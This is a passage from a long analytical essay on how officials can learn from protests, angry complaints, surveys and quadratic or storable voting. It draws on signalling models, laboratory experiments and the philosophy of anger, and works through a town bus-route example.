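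Hill's candidates would most like to identify those 150 regulars, while Lohmann's leader ignores them. Both are right, because they are trying to learn different things. The regulars' sacrifice is good evidence of how much the old route matters to them, but poor evidence that the new route strands patients, since they would have come anyway. An official who dismisses "the usual people" may therefore be right that the new route doesn't strand patients, yet badly underestimate how much the old one matters to the regulars.

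Discounting also guards against the unrepresentative turnout that can arise when taking part is a burden. *Meetings with costly participation* (Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner, 2000) models meetings where the decision is a compromise among whoever attends. In the model, few people come, and those who do hold extreme positions. If the compromise is the attendees' median position, the outcome is likely to be random. An official who only learns from the attendees can allow for who tends to come, but a meeting that lets them decide has no such correction.

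Lohmann (1994) argues in *Information Aggregation through Costly Political Action* that even informative protest can make a mistaken result more likely when a vote follows, because the vote already pools some of what people know and the protest can add noise. Lohmann has also used signalling to explain real protests, including the Leipzig demonstrations of 1989.

### Why a huge crowd can be no evidence at all

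Battaglini (2017), in *Public Protests and Policy Making*, proved that if each citizen's own evidence is too imprecise, an official learns nothing from a petition or protest, however many informed citizens there are. So the official may learn nothing from ten thousand protesters who each have only a slight reason to think the route is harmful, even though together they should have a strong one.

An experiment in *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests* (Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini, 2020) shows the reason most clearly. It was run in a New York University laboratory and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site. A computer picks one of two jars with equal probability. The Gold Jar holds 60 gold balls and 40 silver ones, and the Silver Jar holds the reverse. Each of five "citizens" privately sees the colour of one ball and may send a free message, "Do not choose the Silver Jar".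 A "policymaker" sees how many messages were sent and tries to name the jar the computer picked. In one version, the payoffs are set so that the policymaker should name the Gold Jar only if it is at least 77% likely to be the right one, while the citizens want it named if it is at least 13% likely.

Suppose citizens send the message only when they see a gold ball. The policymaker then needs four messages to be convinced. Consider a citizen who has seen a silver ball. Her choice matters only if exactly three of the other four citizens send the message. The five balls would then be three gold and two silver, making the Gold Jar 60% likely. She needs only 13%, so she should send the message. Every citizen with a silver ball can reason the same way, so everyone sends the message and the policymaker should ignore it. Adding more citizens doesn't help, because a citizen's choice still matters only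 when the others leave the policymaker one message short of being convinced, and by then their evidence outweighs her own.

The argument depends on the policymaker being free to decide after seeing the messages. If she could commit in advance to act once she received a fixed number of them, the protest would work like an election, and the citizens' evidence would generally accumulate. But *Slacktivism* (Ginzburg, 2019) studied government petition sites, where a set number of signatures triggers a result and signing takes a little effort. It found that even there, information may fail to accumulate if each signer's evidence is weak enough.

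Participants were more honest than the theory predicted, letting the colour of their ball influence their messages even when strategic reasoning favoured ignoring it. But as Battaglini and colleagues expected, messages were less informative when the two sides' interests were far apart, and policymakers paid them less attention. Messages became more informative again when citizens could see the balls of everyone in their group of five. One silver ball cuts the odds of the Gold Jar by a third, while five cut them to about an eighth of their starting value, which can be enough to make a group hold back. On Mechanical Turk, the policymakers' choices improved as well. Strangers guessing the colour of a jar are in a very different situation from neighbours fighting for a bus, and nobody in the experiment could lie to their group. Still, the results give a reason to doubt that protesters who have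 talked to each other first are simply echoing one another.

In Battaglini's model, the official and the citizens would agree if they knew all the facts. Chen (2025), in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, adds the possibility that they would not. The new route might save the council money but leave riders a little worse off, so the council would want it and the riders wouldn't. Endorsing the plan or objecting to it takes riders no effort. As the number of riders grows, the council learns almost nothing from each message, and it cannot fully learn the facts even from an unlimited number of them. A rider's message matters only when the others leave the council undecided, and when the response is large and informative, that happens only if the plan is middling or bad. She dislikes the plan in both cases, so she objects regardless of what she has seen. When the two sides' interests already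 differ by a moderate amount, even a tiny chance that they would disagree if they knew all the facts ruins communication that would otherwise work perfectly.

Chen's result is a problem for any consultation that thousands of people can answer for free, and a bigger one once software can write the answers. But it depends on people thinking hard about the one situation in which their message would be decisive, and the jar experiment suggests they only partly do. It also applies only to bare approvals and objections, not to letters with details the council can check, such as where the walk to the new stop crosses a main road.

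### Turnout as an informal election

Ekmekci and Lauermann (2024), in *Information Aggregation in Large Protests*, bring the burden of attending back into this kind of model. They treat a protest as an informal election in which turnout matters but no rule sets in advance how many people are enough. Each citizen has some evidence, and attending is more of a burden for some than for others. Some may even enjoy marching. Activists also come whatever the facts are, and the official can't tell them apart from the other protesters.

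People who find marching very burdensome never come, and activists, who enjoy it, always do. Only the people in between decide based on their evidence, so everything the official can learn comes from them. How much she learns depends on how much their evidence changes turnout, compared with how much the number of activists varies. Suppose the council expects 1,200 people if the new route is harmful and 1,000 if it isn't, and 1,200 come. If the number of activists typically varies by about 100 either way (its standard deviation), this turnout is 7.4 times as likely if the route is harmful as if it isn't. A council that gave harm a 20% chance should now give it 65%. If the number of activists varies by 400, the same turnout is only 1.13 times as likely if the route is harmful, and the council should move from 20% to 22%.

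Such a protest can be more informative when attending takes time, money or risk. Suppose attending has no such burden, and the official is so reluctant to change course that if one more protester would tip her decision, everybody would want to be that protester. Then everybody comes, whatever their evidence, as in the jar experiment. A burden keeps some people at home, especially those whose evidence points the other way, because they have less to gain. Where people with different evidence would already disagree about tipping the decision, burdens only reduce what the official can learn. Ekmekci and Lauermann also find that citizens who care too much about the outcome can damage their own credibility, because they will put up with any burden. An official who wants to know the facts therefore learns most from a crowd that cares a moderate amount.

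Researchers disagree about whether this works for large crowds. Battaglini and colleagues object that one person's chance of tipping the decision is tiny in a big protest, so anyone who finds protesting a real burden will stay home and anyone who enjoys marching will come, regardless of the evidence. Only people who are almost exactly indifferent to marching itself would reveal anything. Ekmekci and Lauermann reply that protesters may care about everyone the decision affects. As the population grows, each person's chance of making the difference shrinks, but the number of people who would benefit rises enough to offset this. With purely selfish citizens the same forces operate, but much less noise is enough to stop communication. The disagreement therefore depends on how public-spirited protesters are, which the models can't settle.

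Turnout can also become uninformative because citizens expect an official to ignore it. They then have no reason to come for the sake of influencing her decision, so the crowd consists of activists and people who like crowds, and she loses nothing by ignoring it. This outcome is always possible in the model, and a small increase in noise can make an informative protest completely uninformative. Politicians who dismiss protesters as paid, as Donald Trump did with those who opposed Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court, are in effect claiming that the noise is large. If enough people believe them, the claim may become truer.

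In Ekmekci and Lauermann's model, when there can be two rival protests, one for a policy and one against, often only one survives. If the official takes less notice of one protest, fewer people join it, which gives her even less reason to notice it. Ekmekci and Lauermann suggest this may be one reason people often march against a new motorway or airport but rarely for one.

### What the models take for granted

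All of these models assume that people are free to act or stay home. If an employer sends its staff to a rally, their attendance shows how much they value their jobs. Repression makes people seem to care less than they do. In Hill's example nobody can gain more than 6 from the decision, so if the police make the burden of marching greater than that, even the most desperate rider stays home, and the council can't tell whether she cares.

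The sacrifices people make to protest also have to be comparable, or at least known. For a healthy retired taxpayer who enjoys company, an afternoon outside the town hall might be a sacrifice of only 0.1, so she would go even if she hardly cared about the route. For the woman who rides the old bus to dialysis, it might be a sacrifice of 4. Her chance of saving the route is worth 0.5625 × 6 = 3.375 to her, so she stays home although her stake is the largest in town. Hill answers, correctly, that what matters is the sacrifice to the person making it. A billionaire has to give far more than $1,000 to show as much concern as someone living from one payday to the next shows by giving $1,000. The political scientist LaGina Gause has made the same argument about protesters with few resources. But the official still has to work out how much of a sacrifice an afternoon is for each person in the crowd,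 and if she treats all afternoons as equal, she will overrate the people with time to spare.

Finally, the official must have some use for knowing how much people care. Hill's candidates pay attention because their promises have more effect on the vote of a resident who cares intensely, and the officials in the other models want the policy that fits the facts. Neither motive has much effect on a council that signed the bus contract before it invited comments. The council would gain nothing by learning how much the riders care, so riders who know about the contract have little reason to spend a Saturday protesting.

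## Is anger a strong preference or a claim to have been wronged?

Some people protest even after a decision is final, when they have little reason to according to models of costly protest. A simple explanation is that they are angry because they think an authority wronged them, and they want it to admit that. If so, their anger shows how badly they want something, but it also involves a claim about what somebody did, which can be true or false.

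### How anger can be mistaken

A woman who prefers tea to coffee isn't making a mistake, whatever the facts about tea and coffee. But if she is angry because she thinks a colleague stole money from her desk, and then she finds the money in her coat, she was mistaken and no longer has a reason to be angry.

Many philosophers hold that anger has content, meaning that an angry person sees some event as a wrong that somebody committed. She can be right about part of this and wrong about the rest. Lepoutre, in *Rage Inside the Machine*, compares three people. A civil rights activist furious about racial segregation in 1960s America was right that it was wrong and right about how serious it was. A white supremacist who rages at a black family for moving in next door is wrong altogether. A car worker whose employer dismissed him unfairly, for reasons unrelated to migrant labour, is right that he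 was wronged but wrong about who did it if he blames immigrants.

Anger can have content without being a belief. People can be angry with a friend who they know did nothing wrong, much as they can fear a spider they know is harmless.

Hildebrand and Jackson (2025), in *Reframing Affective Injustice*, doubt that anyone can apply a standard of correctness to anger. The anger would have to match the offence in size as well as in kind, yet one self-respecting person answers a mean remark with a shout and another with silence. They add that customs differ, citing a comparison in which Americans associate anger with yelling and Belgians associate it with withdrawing. This makes it hard to judge how angry someone should be. It is much less of an obstacle to judging whether the colleague took the money, which is usually what an investigator needs to know.

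### Srinivasan's argument

The best-known recent defence of anger, Srinivasan's *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), builds on this idea. It begins with a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union between the black American writer James Baldwin and William F. Buckley Jr., founder of the conservative magazine *National Review*. The motion was that the American dream had come at the expense of black Americans. Baldwin said that he had picked the cotton and built the railroads for nothing, "under someone else's whip". Buckley didn't dispute the history and called the situation "dastardly", but he asked what anyone should do about it now and warned that a radical confrontation would end in a fight. Srinivasan calls this kind of advice the counterproductivity critique. Its advocates, from the Stoic philosopher Seneca onward, say people should give up their anger because it makes things worse.

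Srinivasan grants, for the sake of argument, that anger generally does make things worse. Her reasoning then runs as follows.

1. Anger differs from disappointment. Someone who is disappointed that a friend betrayed her wishes that the friend hadn't. Someone who is angry about it sees the betrayal as something the friend shouldn't have done.
2. Anger is therefore apt only if a real moral violation occurred. The angry person must also know about it, be angry because of it, and be angry in proportion to it. A cook who learns that a guest lied about liking the meal, and stays furious for life, fails the last condition.
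3. Whether anger is apt doesn't depend on its results. If an unfaithful lover says that anger will only lead to more cheating, he may have given his partner a practical reason to calm down, but he hasn't shown that she has nothing to be angry about.
4. Apt anger is valuable in itself. Srinivasan compares it to appreciating a beautiful painting, which is more than knowing that the painting is beautiful. Someone who knew of every injustice and always acted rightly, but felt nothing, would be missing something. People also use anger to call on others to recognise a wrong.
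5. Apt anger sometimes harms the angry person or worsens the injustice.

So some victims have good reasons both to be angry and not to be. Srinivasan concludes that critics must explain why the practical reasons against anger should always outweigh the reasons for it, though she doesn't claim that the reasons for anger always win out. She also argues that having to choose between apt anger and one's own interests is a further injustice, which she calls affective injustice. Baldwin described this bind in a 1961 radio interview. To be black and fairly conscious in America, he said, was "to be in a rage almost all the time", and the first problem was to control the rage so that it didn't destroy you.

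In a later interview with the same title, *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan and Law, 2026), Srinivasan said that Buckley, who opposed civil rights legislation, called black anger counterproductive because he knew how productive it was. If so, the debate is a poor example of the bind, because anger was serving Baldwin's cause. A better example is her newer one, of a Palestinian student in the United States who risks detention and deportation if she speaks out about the war in Gaza. A friend who tells her to keep quiet may be giving sound advice.

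Critics can reply that the student is free to feel angry as long as she doesn't show it. Srinivasan answers that for most people, raising their voice or grimacing is part of being angry. People can learn to be angry without doing these things, as participants in non-violent movements have, but only through long training. Hildebrand and Jackson think it is easier than that to separate feeling from action, so a person can be angry while calmly pursuing justice. They also defend people's right to express anger within moral limits, though they suspect it is usually better to grow out of it.

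Controlling anger also has drawbacks. *Anger, Affective Injustice and Emotion Regulation* (Archer and Mills) reviews the methods of controlling it that psychologists describe. A man who avoids racist colleagues so as not to get angry cuts himself off from part of working life. A woman who stops listening when her colleagues make sexist jokes may stay calm, but she will know less about the sexism around her. An organisation that pressures people to stay calm may receive fewer complaints partly because its members have stopped noticing things to complain about.

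### The case for doing without anger

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, author of *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), objects to anger because an angry person ordinarily wants payback. In Lepoutre's account of her argument, this wish has two explanations, and both count against anger. The angry person may imagine that the offender's suffering will repair the harm, which is irrational, because hurting a murderer doesn't revive the victim. Or she may want to lower the offender's status relative to her own, in which case she is morally at fault for caring so much about status. Nussbaum finds the same wish for payback in some kinds of forgiveness. Prospect's review of the book cites her reading of Paul's letter to the Romans, which advises feeding a hungry enemy because this will heap burning coals on his head.

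Nussbaum makes an exception for what she calls transition-anger, whose whole content is "How outrageous! Something must be done about this." Someone who feels it soon turns from the offence to what would improve matters, and her model for this is Martin Luther King. She also objects to anger on practical grounds, arguing that angry demands make their targets anxious and defensive and so destroy the trust that reformers need. But according to Boston Review's *Anger and the Politics of the Oppressed*, she concedes that oppressed people's anger is a sign that they recognise the wrong, and that anger can move people to protest.

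Srinivasan denies that anger must include a wish for payback. Someone betrayed by a friend may want the friend to understand the betrayal and feel the pain of understanding it, without wanting the friend to break a leg. Paytas (2022), in *Aptness Isn't Enough*, replies that an angry person wouldn't be satisfied with handing over a thoughtful note about the offence, because a note is unlikely to hurt. The example isn't decisive, because the friend could read the note and shrug, which would also frustrate someone who wanted only recognition.

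Paytas's main argument, which doesn't depend on revenge, is that anger can be an accurate response to a wrong without being justified. Envy can be accurate too, since a neighbour may really have the better house, yet most people think envy is an ugly response that they should try to overcome. Paytas suggests that anger is similar because it involves hostility towards another person, which may be bad in itself.

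People can also appreciate an injustice without anger. They can feel compassion for the victims, condemn the act, demand an apology and work to keep it from happening again. When the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius prepared to fight a general who had betrayed him, he told his troops that he most wanted to show the man mercy. Paytas also rejects the suggestion that critics of anger merely serve the powerful, since the Stoic Epictetus had been a slave, and King and Nelson Mandela were targets of racial violence.

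This is a strong reply to Srinivasan's fourth premise, because it is hard to say what a calm campaigner who is compassionate and determined fails to appreciate. Paytas admits that few people can respond to serious wrongs this way. But the reply doesn't refute the first three premises, and an official who only wants to learn from angry people needs only those. Paytas recommends telling a wrongdoer, "I'm not angry, but I am disappointed. You really shouldn't have done that." The speaker makes the same accusation as an angry person would. So officials can't find grievances by looking for heated language, because people may state a grievance calmly or shout about a mere preference.

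### What listeners can learn from an angry speaker

Lepoutre agrees that apt anger has value in itself but points out that enough harm could outweigh it. Lepoutre thinks the better defence is that angry speech can help an audience understand an injustice. People unconsciously mimic the voices and expressions of those around them, so they tend to catch those people's emotions. A listener who has caught a speaker's anger then notices features of the situation she had overlooked, and may sense a wrong she has no word for.

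William Lloyd Garrison, a white abolitionist, described something like this after hearing the first public speech by Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery. Garrison wrote that he had never hated slavery so intensely and now saw the outrage of it far more clearly. But he already opposed slavery, and he didn't explain what had become clearer. Lepoutre's most detailed evidence comes from Douglass's account of his own anger when he learned to read as a slave. Douglass realised that kind treatment and good food made no difference, because the wrong lay in being a slave at all.

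Carmita Wood's case shows that people can be angry about a wrong before they can name it. A male colleague kept making sexual advances to her. She was indignant and bewildered but couldn't say exactly what was wrong with his behaviour. When she and other women talked over such experiences in a group, they developed the concept of sexual harassment. Before then, Wood could hardly have reported her grievance on a form that listed the known kinds of complaint.

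The weakness of Lepoutre's account is that mistaken anger can spread to listeners as easily as apt anger, since anger can persuade people without giving them any facts, as in van Doorn and colleagues' car accident experiment. Lepoutre accepts that nobody can reliably admit only apt anger to public debate, because people often can't tell whether anger is apt until they have listened. But Lepoutre replies that people also mislead each other with statistics and technical jargon, and nobody proposes to do without calm argument. That is a reason to let angry people speak, but their listeners still have to check what they say.

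### Can anger do without grudges and revenge?

Nussbaum and Srinivasan both try to separate a better kind of anger from the wish for revenge, but the philosopher Agnes Callard doubts that anyone can. According to Boston Review's *Against Moral Purity*, she holds that people who bear grudges and seek revenge often reason validly from the wrong done to them.

Callard defends grudges by arguing that if someone steals from you on Monday, it will always be true that he did. Apologies and repayment don't change that, so if the theft was a reason to be angry, it remains one. Revenge follows a similar logic, since the victim treats the wrongdoer by the principle the wrongdoer acted on. According to the psychologists Cameron and Spring in *The Social Life of Anger*, Callard concludes that victims are morally compromised whether they get angry or acquiesce.

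Herman, in *What's Past Is Prologue*, compares a rotten window frame with a theft. A homeowner may be angry to discover the rot, but she gets over it once someone repairs the window, even though it will always be true that the frame rotted. So the permanence of the past can't by itself make anger permanent. Theft is different because a person did it, which also means the thief can do something about it. By apologising and making amends, he can accept that what happens next is up to the victim. Once he does, Herman writes, the wrong's "teeth have been pulled," though it remains in the past.

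Herman seems right about most thefts. That leaves Callard's narrower point that someone who stays angry after an apology need not have made any factual mistake. In a separate essay, *Anger Management*, Callard calls anger both a moral sense and a "vengeful fog". Angry people may see a wrong that everyone else has missed, and yet approve of cruelties they would normally condemn, such as mocking someone's looks. So an official can believe an angry letter and still refuse what the writer demands.

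### The strength of a wish and the strength of a claim

Callard also describes going to post a birthday present to a friend, remembering that he had given her nothing, and being tempted to throw it away. If she decided to post it and found the post office closed, it would make no sense to throw it away as the next best thing, the way she might order her second choice in a restaurant if the first had run out. While she is angry, she sees a thoughtless man who doesn't deserve a present, and when the anger passes, she sees a friend she would like to please. She can't hold both views at once, so she has no single ranking of the two options. This is one anecdote, and plenty of angry people do weigh their options, but it is a reason to be careful about reading anger as a very strong preference.

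Even a genuine preference doesn't determine how much other people owe the person who has it. In *Preference and Urgency* (1975), T. M. Scanlon imagines a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. His claim on other people's help is still weaker for the monument than for food, even if both would require the same sacrifice from them. Scanlon calls the strength of such a claim its urgency. People judge it by how important the interest is, using a standard that those with different tastes could all accept. A believer may object that such a standard favours ordinary interests over religious ones, but without one, people could strengthen their claims on others simply by wanting things more.

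Scanlon was writing about requests for help, but the distinction also applies to complaints about wrongs. Suppose a town's works department cuts down a tree in Ana's garden to give drivers a better view, although she had sent it papers proving that the tree was hers. Next door, a storm fells Ben's identical tree. Each of them valued the tree at $3,000 and receives that amount from an insurer, so in money terms both are fully compensated. Ben has nothing left to complain about, but Ana can still complain that the department ignored her papers.

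An analyst might try to count Ana's grievance as a further loss of $1,000. If a cousin then gave her $1,000, the analyst's total for her would return to zero, although the department had admitted nothing. If the better view were worth $100 to each of fifty drivers, their $5,000 gain would exceed her $4,000 loss, and the analyst would conclude that the crew was right to cut down the tree. The amount assigned to the grievance would also depend on Ana's temperament. If she were placid, it would shrink almost to nothing, though the department would still have ignored her papers.

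Wallace (2024), in *The Politics of Grievance and Other Pathologies of Influence*, explains why the cousin's money doesn't help. Some obligations are owed to particular people, and breaking one damages the relationship with them. Both sides can repair it through acknowledgement, apology and amends, but a cousin can't apologise on the department's behalf. Wallace's account also helps to identify false grievances. A boss who yells at his staff about a mess he made himself is angry, but they have nothing to acknowledge because they did nothing wrong.

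Officials weigh a preference against other people's preferences, but they answer a claim by finding out whether it is true and, if it is, responding to the person who made it. They can find a claim true and still decide against that person. If the roots had been about to rupture a gas main, the crew might have had to cut down the tree whatever Ana's papers proved, but the department would still have owed her an explanation.

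Utilitarians reply that wrongs matter only through their effects on people. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that to have a right is to have something society ought to protect, and that the only reason to protect it is the general good. A department that ignores proof of ownership leaves everyone less secure in their gardens. A careful analyst would already count the distress and lost trust, and with this insecurity added, the drivers' $5,000 no longer looks like enough. An apology is useful on this view because it relieves distress and restores trust, which the cousin's money wouldn't do. Utilitarians can also explain why a petty grievance shouldn't stop a town from building a hospital.

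The reply works well for most real wrongs, but it fails to persuade many people when a wrong has no effects. If Ana had died before the crew arrived and nobody ever learned about the papers, a utilitarian would have only the loss of the tree to regret. Critics think this shows that the theory leaves something out, though neither they nor utilitarians can prove their case to the other side. Utilitarians answer that moral instincts are unreliable in such unusual cases because they come from ordinary life, where wrongs nearly always have effects.

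This dispute matters much less in practice. Even a utilitarian planner has to know whether a letter expresses a wish or a grievance, because the effects of her response depend on it. Money may fully settle Ben's loss, but Ana may see money without an apology as an attempt to buy her silence. People who never wrote in will also lose trust, possibly for years. The planner can't estimate any of this if her file records Ana's complaint only as a $1,000 loss.

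## Could a better survey or ballot replace protest?

A planner who can't tell whether a letter expresses a wish or a grievance could ask the person who sent it, and could ask everyone else in town the same question. There is a strong case for surveying people instead of waiting for them to march. In Hill's three-resident example, the burden of protesting used up three-quarters of the gain from learning who cared. Marches also attract people with free afternoons and miss people on dialysis, who could fill in a questionnaire at home. A random sample reaches people who never write to anyone, and a campaign group can't enlarge it by hiring buses to bring in supporters.

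The usual objection is that residents will exaggerate because it is easy to do so. In score voting, which *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) compares with newer systems, voters grade every option from 0 to 5 or 10. They have little reason to hold back, because a high grade for one option doesn't limit the grades they can give others. Some economists would instead give each person a limited budget. In *Quadratic Voting*, an introduction by RadicalxChange, an organisation that promotes the idea, everyone has a fixed amount of "voice", and using more on one issue leaves less for the others. People still have to give something up to express a strong preference, but they give up influence over other decisions instead of the time a protest takes.

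### Buying votes with credits

In quadratic voting, every voter receives the same number of credits to spend on votes across many decisions. Casting v votes on an issue costs v² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Each additional vote on an issue costs 2 credits more than the one before.

In the town of sixty taxpayers and forty riders, suppose that closing the route is worth 100 credits to each taxpayer and keeping it is worth 200 to each rider. Suppose also that everyone expects each vote she buys to raise her side's chance of winning by 2 percentage points. A vote is then worth 0.02 × 200 = 4 credits to a rider and 2 to a taxpayer. Each rider buys a second vote, which costs 3 credits, but not a third, which costs 5. Each taxpayer stops after one. The riders cast 80 votes and the taxpayers 60, the same totals as in the welfare sum, and the route stays open.

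More generally, a voter with stake s, who thinks each vote adds p to her side's chance, buys the number of votes v that maximizes psv − v². This is v = ps/2, so her votes are proportional to her stake. Lalley and Weyl (2018) prove in *Quadratic Voting* that only a quadratic price does this for every combination of stakes. If v votes cost v³, a rider would buy only 1.41 times as many votes as a taxpayer, and the riders would lose by 57 to 60. If every vote cost a flat 3 credits, taxpayers would buy none, and a single rider could decide the vote by spending all her credits.

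The proof assumes that all voters agree on p. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) shows that this is false when everyone reasons strategically, but approximately true for almost all voters in a large electorate. The welfare lost is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters. Participants in laboratory experiments also cast votes roughly in proportion to their stakes, with some noise. Lalley and Weyl still call high-stakes political uses speculative and advise against them until people have tried the system on a smaller scale.

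### Saving votes for what matters

Storable votes are a simpler system without prices. Each voter has a stock of votes to distribute over a series of yes-or-no decisions. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005) studied the system in theory and in experiments in *Minorities and Storable Votes*. In one version, each voter gets a regular vote on each decision and a single bonus vote to add to any of them. Suppose the bus route is one of four decisions. If all forty riders use their bonus votes on it while the sixty taxpayers spread theirs evenly over all four, the riders win by 80 to 75. If the taxpayers also cared most about the route, they would win by 120 to 80. The minority wins only if it cares more than the majority does, which Dahl thought no rule could arrange.

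Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tested bonus votes and a simplified form of quadratic voting on four measures that campaigners were preparing for California's November 2016 ballot. The measures covered bilingual schooling, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public borrowing. They recruited 647 Californians on Mechanical Turk. Each participant divided 100 points among the measures to show how much each mattered, and then voted under one of the two systems.

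On all four measures, both systems produced the same winner as ordinary majority voting. To see how often the results might differ, the researchers drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each group. A minority won at least one measure in about 35% of them with storable votes and 30% with quadratic votes. The researchers then scored the outcomes by the points on the winning sides, with 0% as the expected result of tossing coins and 100% as the best possible result. Storable votes scored 85%, compared with 71% for majority voting, and quadratic votes scored 98%, compared with 94%.

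These gains are smaller than the theory might suggest, and the differences in averages were not statistically significant. Quadratic voting also lowered total welfare in 31% of the simulations where it gave a minority a victory, though this fell to 13% when the researchers pooled the two groups and simulated everyone's votes. One problem was that 40% of participants put everything on a single measure, while theory recommended this for 24%. *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) tested the bonus vote earlier and reported more encouraging results when the minority felt especially strongly. The minority won at least one contest 15 to 30% of the time, and total welfare rose in 85 to 95% of those cases.

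### A questionnaire with a budget

Governments could use the same idea in surveys without changing how anyone votes. *Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) compared three ways of asking 3,551 American adults about ten policies, including gun control, abortion and the minimum wage. One group rated each policy on a Likert scale, from strong opposition to strong support. Another group used the same scale and also rated how important each issue was to them. The third group had 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the ten policies, and casting n votes on a policy took n² credits.

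The trouble with the ordinary scale is that many people choose the strongest answer, some because they care intensely and others because they are repeating their party's position. Casting ten votes on abortion would use up all of a respondent's 100 credits, so people who answer out of party loyalty have a reason to hold back.

The researchers tested whether people who gave stronger answers also did more to act on them. Participants entered a lottery with $100 prizes and decided how much of a prize they would give to a group campaigning on immigration or guns. Four months later, some of them could write to their senators about abortion and minimum-wage bills, or cut a payment to a stranger whose donations they disliked.

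All three methods worked to some extent, and the ordinary scale did better than its critics might expect. Adding the importance question produced no statistically significant improvement. The quadratic survey was clearly better than the ordinary scale for the two donation tasks. With the quadratic survey, the difference in gun donations between people at opposite ends of the scale was 0.59 standard deviations larger. The quadratic survey had at least a twofold advantage over the ordinary scale for the later tasks, but the sample was smaller, and the researchers could not rule out that it did no better than the ordinary scale with the importance question.

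The method also revealed differences that the ordinary scale had hidden. Nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay for men and women, but in the quadratic survey, the share of women rose with the number of votes people bought for it. However, 6% of participants dropped out of the quadratic version, compared with 1% for the others, and its answers were noisier as well as more informative.

A questionnaire can partly predict who will give money or write a letter. But giving up a share of a lottery prize is a much smaller sacrifice than marching past a line of police, and nobody has shown that a questionnaire can predict who will march.

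### Collusion and unequal stakes

Under quadratic voting, one resident can use 100 credits to cast ten votes, but a hundred residents using one credit each can cast a hundred. A group that recruits indifferent neighbours therefore gets more influence for the same credits. A participant in *Quadratic voting and collusion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, uses "collusion" to mean getting around the quadratic rule by spreading votes across people. Another participant asks how anyone could tell it from solidarity, such as the Teamsters union's support for the civil rights movement.

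Under quadratic voting, people can gain influence by coordinating their votes. Suppose Ana cares only about the bus and Ben only about the library. Each has 100 credits, and the price of votes on a cause is the square of their number, so each can buy ten votes for their own cause. If they agree to spend 50 credits on each cause, each buys 7.07 votes for the bus and 7.07 for the library, and each cause gets about 14 votes instead of ten. Weyl, who helped to invent the system, estimated in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (2015) that collusion usually makes it less efficient, though only slightly in plausible cases. The estimates rely on approximations. If they are too optimistic, the beneficiaries would be well-organised groups, which can already flood an agency with form letters.

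Unequal stakes are a deeper problem, because equal budgets measure what matters most to each person, not how much it matters compared with other people's concerns. For example, a disabled tenant could lose her bus, clinic, home help and flat in four separate decisions. Each matters enormously to her, so she spends 25 of her 100 credits on each and gets five votes per decision. Her neighbour mildly dislikes the bus's noise and has no interest in the other three decisions, so he puts all 100 credits into ten votes against the bus and gets twice her influence over the route. Letting people save credits for later ballots would help only if her troubles end. Using money in place of credits would avoid the fixed budget but give more power to the rich. Lalley and Weyl assume that society has divided the credits fairly and that each decision is minor for everyone, but the bus decision isn't minor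 for a tenant who rides the bus to dialysis.

Casella and Sanchez's test can't settle this, because they also judged welfare by having each person divide 100 points. Cavaillé and colleagues likewise question whether two people who each buy three votes for a proposal care about it equally.

Someone also has to choose the issues. Cavaillé and colleagues chose their ten and have not yet tested how adding an eleventh, such as a wealth tax, would change people's votes on the rest. Two of Casella and Sanchez's four measures never reached the November ballot, so no voting system could have recorded on election day how much Californians cared about them.

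### Rising incomes and falling satisfaction

A survey can avoid a fixed list by asking a question so general that any trouble could affect the answer. Gallup asks people to imagine a ladder with the best possible life for them at the top and the worst at the bottom, and to say which step they are on. The World Bank has used the answers to describe what happened in Arab countries before the uprisings that began in Tunisia in late 2010.

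By the usual measures, many of these countries were doing well. *Unhappy Development* (Arampatzi, Burger and colleagues, 2018) reports that extreme poverty was falling in every developing economy in the region except Yemen. In many of them, spending by the poorest 40% of people was growing faster than the average. Child mortality was down, school enrolment was up and income inequality was moderate. A 2010 ranking of 177 countries by how close they were to state failure put Libya 111th and Tunisia 118th, which suggested both were fairly stable. But average scores on the 0-to-10 ladder fell from 5.5 in 2007 to 4.6 in 2010 in Egypt, and also fell substantially in Tunisia, Syria, Libya and Yemen.

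The development measures could rise while life got worse. If food prices go up, families spend more, and an analyst who judges living standards by spending may record an improvement. Enrolment figures include pupils whose teachers don't turn up and whose parents pay for private lessons instead. Arampatzi and colleagues also suggest that young people expected more because they were better educated than their parents, but couldn't find good jobs. They cite another of Hirschman's ideas, in which drivers stuck in a tunnel are hopeful when the next lane starts to move, but become furious if their own lane stays blocked.

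This case is good evidence for better surveys because it shows that one welfare metric can miss discontent that another catches. Dissatisfaction with living standards contributed most to the fall, followed by worsening job prospects, while corruption came to matter more over time. These were also the main complaints protesters later reported to the Arab Barometer, a regional survey project.

But a fall of 0.9 on a ladder doesn't show whom people blame or whether they will put up with it. Growth and happiness have also diverged in several other countries, so a falling average is a poor predictor of revolt. The researchers connected the fall to the protesters' complaints after the uprisings, which had surprised most experts and policymakers. They add that people who accept subsidies and public jobs in return for political support may at first complain about their living standards rather than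 the system responsible. The ladder may then record their unhappiness but not their political complaint.

### Questions nobody asked

A council survey would probably not include the bus riders' complaint about the contract, because the council would have to ask about its own conduct. No survey could have listed Carmita Wood's complaint before it had a name. Protest organisers choose their own subject and can change it. The French Yellow Vests began by opposing a fuel tax and went on to demand referendums that citizens could call.

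Better design can narrow this gap. A survey can include a blank box, and a ballot can include any measure that gets enough signatures, as California's does. But these remedies bring back some features of protest, because collecting signatures is itself collective action, and somebody still has to read the answers in the box, just as with letters.

### Hidden opposition

People may also hide what they think. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) calls it preference falsification when people publicly express a preference that differs from their private one. Kuran wanted to explain why the revolutions in France in 1789, Russia in 1917 and Iran in 1978–79 seem inevitable in hindsight but surprised nearly everyone at the time. In September 1977, a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who would lead the revolution, told associates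 that the Shah would manage to put out the fire.

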